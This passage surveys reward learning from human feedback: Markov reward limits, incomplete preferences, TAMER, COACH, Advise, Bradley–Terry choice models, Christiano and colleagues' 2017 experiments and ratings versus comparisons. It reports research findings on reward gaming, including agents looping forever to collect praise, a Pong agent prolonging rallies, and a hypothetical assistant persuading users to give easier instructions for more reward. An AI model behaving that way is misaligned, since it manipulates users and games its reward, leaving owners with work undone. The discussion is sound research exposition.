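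None of these theorems measures how much the owner loses if the agent maximises the closest available Markov reward, a question Skalse and Abate leave open. With the limit on crossings, the robot might always take the detour, which is slower than necessary but harmless. In other cases the result could be much worse, as Marklund and colleagues showed with a three-state environment in which the reward was slightly wrong.

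### Whether preferences are the right target

So far the person has always had a complete ranking of the options, even if a reward function could not capture it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have one. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make emigrating the better option, and for many people it would not.

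Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. A defender of completeness may object that the gaps are irrational because they can cost a person money. Suppose someone prefers job *A* with a bonus to job *A* without it, but cannot compare either with job *B*. This person might swap *A* with the bonus for *B*, then swap *B* for *A* without the bonus, and so lose the bonus. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reply that people can avoid such losses by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. If this reply is right, a perfectly rational person can have goals that no utility function represents.

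The system of Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs of clips that a person could not compare, but the reward model still gave each clip a number, and the agent trained on the difference. The agent could therefore pursue one outcome over another even though nobody had ranked them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the reward hypothesis itself has the same consequence, because anyone who accepts it can encode only goals for which any two options can be compared.

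Another objection, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that people construct preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up. A preference for one answer over another shows only that it seemed better. The reasons behind it involve richer ideas, such as honesty or helpfulness, that take some thought to apply. Judging whether advice was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to achieve. A reward model that has learned the choices without the reasons may misjudge a new case. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that conversation with an AI system may itself shape what a person wants, so a high score for satisfying preferences does not show whether the system respected the person's wishes or changed them.

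David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton make a bold case for a single reward in *Reward is enough* (2021). They suggest that all of a squirrel's many abilities can be understood as serving one cumulative reward, such as keeping hunger away. In their view, a simple reward can produce very complex behaviour in a rich environment, so the simplicity of a single number is not a reason to reject it. They add that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

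The squirrel example supports a claim about how intelligence arises. It gives weaker support to the claim that every human goal has a matching reward, because evolution supplied the squirrel's reward and nobody had to translate a person's wishes into it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a direct reply, disputes both claims. Skalse and Abate's theorems partly support each side. They show that a Markov reward can express weighted combinations of objectives but no other combinations, and that it cannot express attitudes to risk unless the state also includes a running total of the reward the agent has earned.

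Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can work for narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another. The delivery robot is a good candidate because its owner can probably say how many extra steps a clean rug is worth. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead for the standards that go with its role, which the people affected would have to agree on.

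Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a danger in using one reward for many tasks. Suppose an assistant's reward depends on its current instruction, and the assistant maximises its total reward over a long period. Some instructions are easier to satisfy than others, so the assistant can get more reward by persuading its user to give the easy ones. They suggest building systems that rank outcomes within each task but have no preference about which tasks they get. They concede that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

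## What a trainer's "good" or "bad" tells the agent

Even if an owner's goal can be expressed as a reward at each step, the owner still has to communicate it to the robot. The simplest way is to watch the robot and press "good" or "bad". The learning program receives a number, usually +1 or −1, and its designer must decide beforehand what that number measures. This decision is a human model, so premise 4 depends on it.

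The choice is not entirely obvious. If *w* is again 4, the robot at the edge of the rug can start the detour, for a return of −5, or step onto the rug, for a return of −11. To grade these two moves exactly, an owner could use any row of this table.

| What the owner grades | Starting the detour | Stepping onto the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for that one step | −1 | −5 |
| Long-term value of the move | −5 | −11 |
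| Advantage, if the robot usually tosses a coin | +3 | −3 |
| Advantage, if the robot always takes the detour | 0 | −6 |
| Whether the move is right | Right | Wrong |

The detour scores better in every row, but the numbers differ between rows in size and even in sign. A learning rule that works well with one row can fail with another.

### Four readings of a press

The most direct approach is to treat the press as reward. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, name two projects in which this had some success. One was Cobot, the chat-room program of Isbell and colleagues, and the other was a controller for a prosthetic arm, which Patrick Pilarski and colleagues described in 2011. On this reading the press covers only the step just taken, and the agent has to work out the long-term consequences. Q-learning does so by correcting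 its estimate of an action's value after each step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*f* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *f* is the value of the trainer's press, α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next state. If the trainer presses nothing, *f* is 0, so the rule treats the lack of feedback as a reward of 0.

TAMER, the system of Knox and Stone, treats the press as a verdict on the action's long-term value, so the term for the next state disappears:

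*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) ← *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*f* − *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*)]

*Ĥ* is the agent's prediction of the trainer's press, and the agent takes the action with the highest *Ĥ*. The agent skips the update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training. It usually needs no random exploration, since a trainer who keeps pressing "bad" will eventually push an action's prediction below that of some alternative. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared them with algorithms that learned from the game's own score. Those algorithms cleared five lines or fewer by the third game, but the best of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

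MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats the press as the action's advantage over the current policy. It adjusts the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α × *f* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and the gradient ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely. "Good" therefore makes the action more likely, "bad" makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues show that this rule leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the press equals on average the action value minus some quantity that is the same for every action. The advantage meets this condition. A trainer would have to know the agent's policy to give exact advantages, and in practice can only estimate it by watching.

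In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed in *Policy Shaping* that the press is a label, "right" or "wrong", attached to the action. Their algorithm, Advise, has a consistency parameter *C*, the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

P(the action is right) = *C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

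The odds that an action is right start even, and each surplus "right" multiplies them by *C*/(1 − *C*). With *C* = 0.8 that factor is 4, so two surplus labels give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 per cent. With *C* = 0.55 two surplus labels give a probability of only 60 per cent, and with *C* = 0.5 they give no information. If each state has exactly one right action, a "wrong" for crossing the rug also counts in favour of the detour. Advise multiplies the resulting probabilities by those of an ordinary reinforcement learner, which receives a reward from the environment.

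Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the trainer. When every label was correct, Advise's gain over learning from the score alone was about a third larger than the best rival's in Pac-Man and nearly three times as large in Frogger. When only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, Advise did almost no better than learning from the score alone, but all three rivals did worse than that in Pac-Man. But Advise was given the true value of *C*, which a designer would have to guess for a human trainer. If the designer assumes 0.95 for a trainer who is right 60 per cent of the time, each label multiplies the odds by 19 instead of 1.5. The formula also assumes that mistakes are random. If the trainer is consistently wrong about one state, more labels only raise the probability that the agent assigns to the wrong action.

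Only the first of these readings gives the agent a reward function in the ordinary sense, one whose values it adds up over time. TAMER's *Ĥ* is closer to an action value, which is how Kaufmann and colleagues describe it. COACH and Advise learn a policy directly from the trainer's feedback.

### A robot that never arrives

Suppose a robot is learning to walk down a corridor to a goal, and each attempt ends when it arrives. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back, which seems sensible because it favours progress.

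If the robot treats the presses as reward, with no discounting, a step back followed by a step forward earns −0.5 + 1 = +0.5 and leaves it where it was. It can repeat this forever, and its total grows without limit, whereas any walk that reaches the goal ends with a finite total. A robot that maximises its return therefore never reaches the goal, even if arriving earns a huge bonus.

Under TAMER's rule, the same robot goes straight to the goal. At every position, it predicts that the trainer will press +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it steps forward.

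For discount factors between 0 and 1, the robot's choice depends on γ. One step from the goal, arriving is worth 1, while stepping back and forth forever is worth (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²). The robot therefore goes to the goal when γ is below about 0.82 and turns back when it is higher. The loop is worth 0.83 at γ = 0.8, 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and nearly 25 at γ = 0.99.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call this the positive circuits problem. They noticed that earlier researchers had discounted human reward far more heavily than designers discount hand-written rewards, for which γ is rarely below 0.9. Cobot used 0.7, and Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen agent used 0.75. The prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent of its value. They argue that heavy discounting protected these systems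 from loops.

Loops with a positive total are likely because most trainers praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone report that in Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when the agent generally performed worst. Over all sessions, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Knox and Stone found the same pattern in their earlier data from Tetris and Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Of 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game.

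To see how this affects learning, Knox and Stone recruited people online to train a simulated robot in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The trainers could give reward and punishment however they liked. Each trained an agent with one of five discount rates (γ) from 0 to 1. Agents succeeded less often as γ rose. Of the 42 reward models learned in usable sessions, 35 contained at least one loop with positive total reward after training. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised also created such a loop. At each discount rate, the agents that never reached the goal had received more praise relative to punishment than those that did, so someone who saw only the reward totals might have mistaken the failures for the best agents.

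When γ was 0.99 or 1, most trainers adapted by punishing more than they praised, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Most agents still failed despite this adaptation. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the result was the same in Mountain Car. Knox and Stone took 19 reward models that people had trained with TAMER and gave them to agents that looked further ahead. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99.

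Besides acting greedily, Knox and Stone tried another remedy. They sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and let rewards keep accumulating. In the corridor, a robot that walks lap after lap then gets a reward of 1 per step, while one that goes back and forth gets 0.25, so the robot gets more reward by reaching the goal. In the maze, the agents now did about equally well at every discount rate below 1.

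Agents that looked ahead were also better than greedy agents at adapting to change. Knox and Stone blocked the route of agents that had learned to reach the goal. Of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99, 9 found another way, while none trained with γ below 0.9 did. A greedy agent has learned which steps earned praise, which is little help when its surroundings change.

The second remedy, however, relies on thorough planning. When Knox and Stone used a planner that concentrated on states near the agent, as it would have to in a large environment, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that the agent stayed near places it had already visited because praise had made them look good, while places it had never considered kept their starting value of 0.

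### How feedback depends on the learner

Q-learning, TAMER and Advise, as described so far, all assume that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback, whatever the agent has been doing. There were early signs that people do not behave this way. Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite similar findings from other systems, including work by Mark Ho and colleagues (2015), who asked whether people use rewards and punishments to reinforce behaviour or to communicate. If "good" means "yes, like that", a trainer has little reason to repeat it once the learner has understood. Such a trainer also does not intend to reward each step, and so has no reason to check whether the agent could gain reward by repeating a loop of actions.

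Feedback that follows the advantage fades in the same way. The detour's advantage falls from +6 for a delivery robot that always crosses the rug to 0 for one that never does. But tired trainers would also give feedback less often, so fading alone is weak evidence that feedback follows the advantage.

A change of sign would be stronger evidence, because fatigue does not make an owner switch from praise to scolding. Suppose the robot can also cut across a corner of the rug, taking 4 steps with 1 on the rug, for a return of −8. This is an improvement of 3 for a robot that always crosses the rug, but a loss of 3 for one that always takes the detour. An owner who judges by advantage therefore praises the corner route early in training and scolds it later. MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers deliberately change their feedback in this way.

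MacGlashan and colleagues looked for such a change by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every move, the participant set a slider between −50, which included scolding and a mild electric shock, and +50, which included praise and treats. The dog ignored this feedback. It behaved as described for two rounds, then took the alright route in the third round in every group.

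Everyone therefore saw the same first move in that third round, but people who had already seen a bad dog gave it average feedback of +9.8, while those who had seen an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen a good one gave it −10.8. The difference between the first group and the other two was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that people report the advantage. A dog that repeats its usual alright route has an advantage of 0, yet the participants who saw it gave the harshest average score. Perhaps they had lost patience with a dog that was not improving, or were comparing it with the best route instead of its usual one. If people reported the advantage, the good dog that got worse should have received the harshest score. However, the difference between these two groups was not significant.

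Silence is as ambiguous as praise. A program that treats feedback as reward counts silence as 0, and TAMER and COACH make no change in response to it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL, an algorithm by Robert Loftin and colleagues, as treating feedback as evidence about the policy the trainer wants. SABL can also learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, which lets it interpret silence. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 90 per cent of right actions but only 20 per cent of wrong ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that the action was right by 4.5, a stronger signal than one label from an Advise teacher with *C* = 0.8. If a trainer praises freely and rarely punishes, silence would suggest that the action was wrong.

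The program must also work out which action the press refers to. People react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and a robot may make many decisions in that time. TAMER divides the press among recent actions according to how likely it is that the trainer meant each one. MacGlashan's robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so COACH applied each press to the action from six steps earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to neural networks, used a delay of one step, just over a second, and describes the right delay as specific to the trainer and the task.

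### When the learning rule and the feedback disagree

MacGlashan and colleagues tested how algorithms behave when they get feedback they weren't designed for. They used an 8-by-5 grid with the start and the goal at opposite ends of one edge and six cells to avoid between them. A program played the trainer. It gave either the task's own reward (+5 at the goal, −1 on a bad cell and 0 elsewhere), that reward plus +1 for each correct action, or the exact advantage over the agent's current policy. They ran every combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

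| Algorithm | Task reward | Praise for correct actions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned the task | Failed by going round in loops | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts |
| TAMER | Could fail | Best | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved |
| COACH | Poor, but reasonable once feedback could also affect earlier actions | Nearly as good as TAMER | Best |

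Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Q-learning failed when it was praised for correct actions because reaching the goal would have ended the praise, as in the corridor problem. TAMER struggled with the task reward because most steps on the way to the goal earn 0, so a greedy agent can't tell which actions lead there.

COACH looks the most robust in this table, but a later analysis, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), found that it can behave sub-optimally with feedback based on reward, on the correct policy or on advantage. The paper proposes a variant called E-COACH and proves that it converges for each type. This is useful because an agent with a new trainer does not know which type it will get. A person may also mix types, and the proofs do not cover that case.

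A test on a real robot showed a different mismatch. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, using many rapid presses of "good", and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

The update rule explains this response. Suppose the robot predicted a press of 5 for staying and 3.5 for driving forward. If it stays and the trainer presses 1, then with α = 0.5 the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3, which is below the prediction for driving forward. The trainer meant the press as encouragement, but the program treated it as a correction. Under COACH, any positive press makes the action more likely. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. Its trainer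 was one of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked and fitted the feedback to it, so an ordinary owner might not do as well.

TAMER can still work very well when its assumption suits the task. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced its linear model of the trainer with a neural network and applied it to the Atari game Bowling, which the leading reinforcement learning methods of the time had played badly. The network first learned to compress the game's screens into 100 numbers without any human input. Nine people then trained one agent each for 15 minutes, typically giving about a thousand presses. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The agents' average score passed the trainers' after 7 minutes and a professional games tester's after 15. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time.

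Deep TAMER pairs each press *h* with each recent action and minimises the error *weight* × [*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *h*]², where the weight is the probability that the trainer meant that action. Warnell and colleagues found that a weighting from the earlier TAMER work that assumed quick reactions did worse than one that spread the credit evenly over about four seconds. Trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the action that mattered.

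Bowling suits TAMER's interpretation of feedback for the same reason. Trainers pressed a key after seeing the result of the throw, so they could judge its long-term value and not just how it looked. The owner of a delivery robot may have to press "good" or "bad" long before finding out that a parcel is damaged, so the press reflects only a guess about long-term value.

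## Feedback as a noisy choice between options

When an owner presses "bad", the program has to infer what the press measures. A choice between two clips leaves less to infer, because the owner only says which one went better. The program still needs a model of how people choose, since they sometimes pick the worse clip. The usual model assumes these mistakes are common when the clips' returns are close and rare when they are far apart. The same model can be adapted to cover button presses, off switches and spoken instructions.

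### From returns to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength. The chance that a person picks an option is its share of the total strength. Returns can be negative, so reward learning uses the exponential of the return as the strength. For two segments *A* and *B* with returns *G*(*A*) and *G*(*B*), and with ≻ meaning that the person prefers the first to the second,

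P(*A* ≻ *B*) = exp(*G*(*A*)) / [exp(*G*(*A*)) + exp(*G*(*B*))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*G*(*A*)) gives

P(*A* ≻ *B*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*G*(*A*) − *G*(*B*)))]

This is the logistic function of the difference in returns, an S-shaped curve. It equals 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.73 when *A*'s return is higher by 1, 0.88 when it is higher by 2 and 0.993 when it is higher by 5. If both clips began with the same ten steps down a hallway, both returns would fall by 10 and the probability would not change, so no number of comparisons can reveal an amount that is included in every clip's return.

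Many versions multiply the difference by a rationality parameter, β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the better clip. The examples here use β = 1.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that *w* is either 0 or 2 and gives each value probability 0.5. If *w* is 2, crossing the rug has a return of −7 and going round it has −5, so the owner picks the detour with probability 0.88. If *w* is 0, the returns are −3 and −5, so the owner picks the detour with probability 0.12. By Bayes' rule, each choice of the detour multiplies the odds in favour of *w* = 2 by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. One choice raises the robot's belief in *w* = 2 from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

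If the owner then picks the crossing once, the belief drops back to 0.88. A program that assumed every choice was free of error would find no value of *w* that fits all three choices, because the first two require *w* to be above 1 and the third requires it to be below 1.

### Fitting a reward function to many choices

A neural network can represent far too many reward functions for a program to update a belief about each one. The program looks instead for a single reward function that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. To do this it minimises the cross-entropy loss:

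loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(*A* ≻ *B*) + μ₂ log P(*B* ≻ *A*)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person picked *A*, (0, 1) if the person picked *B*, and (½, ½) for a tie.

In the rug example, the model's probability that the owner picks the detour is the logistic function of 2*w* − 2. If the current estimate of *w* is 0 and the owner picks the detour, the loss is −log 0.12, or about 2.1. At *w* = 2 it would be 0.13. The loss is also much steeper at *w* = 0, so a surprising choice moves the estimate further than an expected one.

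If an owner picks the detour nine times out of ten, the estimate of *w* is 2.1. If the owner picks it six times out of ten, the estimate is 1.2. If the owner picks it every time, there is no finite estimate, because the loss keeps falling as *w* grows. Designers prevent this with regularisation, which penalises extreme values.

Learning the right rewards is harder for a network that assigns a separate reward to every step. When the owner picks the detour, the loss pushes up the predicted reward of every step in that clip by the same amount and pushes down that of every step in the crossing, including the step on bare floor. Because the label does not contain the owner's reason, the network can learn to distinguish the rug from the floor only from clips that combine them differently, such as a long and a short trip that both avoid the rug.

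A designer can also put a policy's own probabilities into a loss of this kind and skip the reward function altogether.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues first tested this method at scale, training a policy and a reward model side by side on people's choices between short clips. Their system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show. Three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons so far, predict the person's choice for each pair, and the system shows the pairs on which their predictions vary most. After the person answers, the system retrains the models on the enlarged set of comparisons, rescales and averages their rewards, and trains the policy on the result.

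This way of choosing questions is meant to save the person's time. Suppose the three models estimate *w* at 0.5, 1.2 and 3. Their predicted probabilities that the owner prefers the detour to the crossing are then 0.27, 0.60 and 0.98, so the owner's answer would be very informative. If all three models give a bare-floor step a penalty of 1, they make the same prediction about a 3-step and a 5-step trip on bare floor, and there is no reason to ask the owner to compare those trips.

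Christiano and colleagues also changed the model of the human. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which turns a predicted probability *P* into 0.9*P* + 0.05. Under the original formula, a person comparing two clips whose returns differ by 10 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 times, so one accidental answer would count as very strong evidence against the true reward. The adjustment raises the error rate to about one in 20, which is more plausible for a tired contractor judging hundreds of clips.

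"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" took care that the agents could learn the goal only from comparisons. It blanked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have hinted at failure.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks (MuJoCo) | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
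| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright each time |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

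To measure the effect of human error, they also ran the system with answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the robot task, except with a four-legged robot called Ant. There the humans did better than the program because they had been told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. In Atari games, human labels often did about as well as the program's labels did when there were 40 per cent fewer of them. Short clips of the game Qbert may have been too confusing to judge.

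These results show that people can use comparisons to teach an agent a goal. They are weaker evidence that comparisons can reveal what a person wants, because the contractors worked from written rules. For the hopping robot, for example, the rules put moving to the right first and used height to break ties. The backflip is a better test, since nobody gave the system a reward for it, but the researchers supplied the feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it. Each result with human feedback on the robot tasks and games also comes from a single run.

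Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using artificial answers. Choosing questions by disagreement was a crude method, and random questions worked better on some tasks. Single frames were much less informative than clips. The tests also provided evidence that people must keep giving feedback during training. When the system collected all its comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

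By the end, human labelling no longer cost far more than computing. A day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36.

### Presses, switches and sentences as choices

Jeon and colleagues extend the choice model to feedback that does not look like a choice. Their method, called reward-rational choice, requires a designer to specify two things. The first is the set of options, *C*, from which the person was choosing, even if nobody listed them. The second is a grounding function, ψ, which says what robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is then

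P(*c*) = exp(β × *G*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β × *G*(ψ(*c*′)))

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, *G* is their average return. This rule is the Boltzmann choice model. With two clips as the options, and each clip standing for itself, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clips themselves |
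| Demonstration | Every route the owner could have steered | That route |
| "Good" or "bad" | The two buttons | "Good": the route the robot took. "Bad": the route the owner expected |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Pressing: the route so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the robot's route to its end |
| Instruction | Every sentence the owner might have used | All routes that fit the sentence, with equal probability |

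The grounding of "bad" is based on MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge an agent against what they have come to expect. If the owner expected the detour and the robot crossed the rug, pressing "bad" is equivalent to choosing the detour in a comparison, and it multiplies the odds of *w* = 2 against *w* = 0 by 7.4. If the owner expected the robot only to cut the corner of the rug, with a return of −4 − *w*, the same press multiplies those odds by 2.7. Interpreting the press therefore requires the route the owner expected, which the robot may never have seen.

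When the robot does exactly what the owner expected, the two buttons stand for the same route, so the formula predicts that the owner will press "good" and "bad" equally often. But Knox and Stone found that real trainers mostly praise. The option set also leaves out silence, which can be informative.

The method is most useful for the off switch, because it lets the robot learn about the reward from what looks like only a command to stop. Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 10 and the robot is about to cross the rug. Carrying on has a return of 10 − 3 − 2*w*, and stopping has a return of 0. If *w* is 2, carrying on is better by 3, and the owner presses the switch with probability 0.05. If *w* is 5, stopping is better by 3, and the probability is 0.95. One press therefore multiplies the odds of *w* = 5 against *w* = 2 by 20, and the robot can use this evidence in other rooms. If the owner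 watches and does not press the switch, that is equally strong evidence for *w* = 2.

Instructions work similarly. Taken literally, "keep off the rug" permits the robot to stand still all day. But an owner who wanted that could have said "stay there", which fits the wish much better. The formula accounts for this because its denominator includes the sentences the owner did not use.

Since every kind of feedback gives a probability, a program can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind, or work out which kind would be most informative. Jeon and colleagues tested the second approach in grid worlds with a simulated person. It was best to request demonstrations at first, when the program had little information, and comparisons later, for fine adjustments.

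A designer has to guess the options and the value of β, and a wrong guess can lead the robot to the wrong reward. Jeon and colleagues note this danger for options that nobody observes. In a comparison, at least the options are known, because they are the two clips the person saw.

### Why the rule is exponential

So far the exponential has been a matter of convenience. Jeon and colleagues justify it with the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

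Jeon and colleagues model such a person as someone whose average return falls short of the best available by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall. Suppose *w* is 2 and the owner can pick the detour (−5), the corner route (−6) or the crossing (−7). Each of these patterns falls short of −5 by an average of 0.42:

| Detour | Corner | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
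| 0.79 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Jeon and colleagues choose between the patterns using the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, −Σ P(*c*) log P(*c*), measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The principle is to choose the most spread-out pattern that fits the known facts, because any other would assume information that the modeller doesn't have. The first pattern, for instance, assumes that the owner never picks the crossing, which doesn't follow from the shortfall.

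The rest is calculus. Maximising the entropy while holding the average return fixed requires, for every option,

log P(*c*) = β × *G*(*c*) + constant

Here β is the multiplier that enforces the fixed average. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the Boltzmann rule. In the example, β is 1 and the rule gives the third pattern. A smaller average shortfall means a larger β. A perfect chooser has ε = 0 and an infinite β, while someone who picks at random has a β of 0 and, in the example, an average shortfall of 1.

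This is a good argument for using the rule when a modeller knows only how well a person does on average, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Jeon and colleagues go too far in concluding that satisficing and Boltzmann choice are equivalent, because the derivation replaces a threshold that each choice must pass with a condition on the average. An owner who satisfices in Simon's original sense might accept any route with a return of at least −6. That owner would accept the detour or the corner but never pick the crossing, whereas the Boltzmann rule always leaves some chance of it.

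### Ratings against comparisons

Comparisons are easy to model, but they may not be the best feedback to ask for. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, while a rating on a five-point scale can give up to 2.3 bits. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that someone who compares two terrible clips cannot say that both are terrible. An agent may then improve on bad behaviour without learning how far it still is from good behaviour.

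Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people can give them more consistently than scores. They also tested both kinds of feedback without human inconsistency, training the reward model either on the exact total reward of each clip or only on which clip in each pair was better. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even though they contained less information, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to fit. In Atari, where the scores were effectively reduced to plus, minus or zero, neither method was consistently better.

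Ratings in a few classes avoid the problem of widely varying scores, but they need their own human model. White and colleagues rescale the predicted returns to run from 0 to 1 and divide that range into classes, with boundaries that depend on the rater. If the owner has called 3 clips out of 10 "bad", the first boundary goes just above the three lowest predicted returns, so a harsh and a lenient rater can express the same reward. A rating is most probable when the predicted return falls in the middle of its class, and training makes the actual ratings as probable as possible.

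The loss pulls every clip in a class towards the middle of the class, although one "good" trip may be considerably better than another. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) prove in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that the loss can therefore reject the rater's true reward function even when the ratings contain no errors.

Their own method, R4, takes one clip from each class and ranks these clips by predicted return. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²]/3, or 2/3. Swapping the ranks of the first and third clips would reduce it to zero. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so training uses a smoothed version that changes gradually with the predicted returns.

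Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no errors, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that rank every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. With random errors, the method still finds the right order as long as better clips get better ratings on average.

R4 therefore uses ratings only for the order they imply, which makes them an efficient way to collect comparisons. Wirth and colleagues had already observed that ratings can be converted into preferences, but not the reverse. If an owner sorts 100 clips evenly into five classes, the ratings imply an order for 4,000 pairs, whereas showing the same clips two at a time gives 50 comparisons. But each rating affects 80 of those 4,000 pairs, so one careless rating does more damage than one careless comparison. A rater whose standards rise during the session will also put equally good clips in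 different classes, whereas two clips shown together are judged by the same standard.

### What the experiments can settle

Much of the evidence comes from simulated people. White and colleagues found that ratings beat comparisons on a walking task when the scale had five or six classes, and on a four-legged robot when it had two or three. More classes helped on the walking task but hurt on the robot. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against three comparison-based methods and the earlier rating method on six simulated robot tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods on three tasks and reached significantly higher final returns on four tasks. The feedback budget favoured comparisons, because each one used two clips but counted as a single piece of feedback.

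Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description, which judge a group of similar situations instead of a particular clip. They generated 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback in each of ten environments. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in a variety of environments, and descriptions generally did best. When they added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. However, that agreement was a poor predictor of the agent's final performance.

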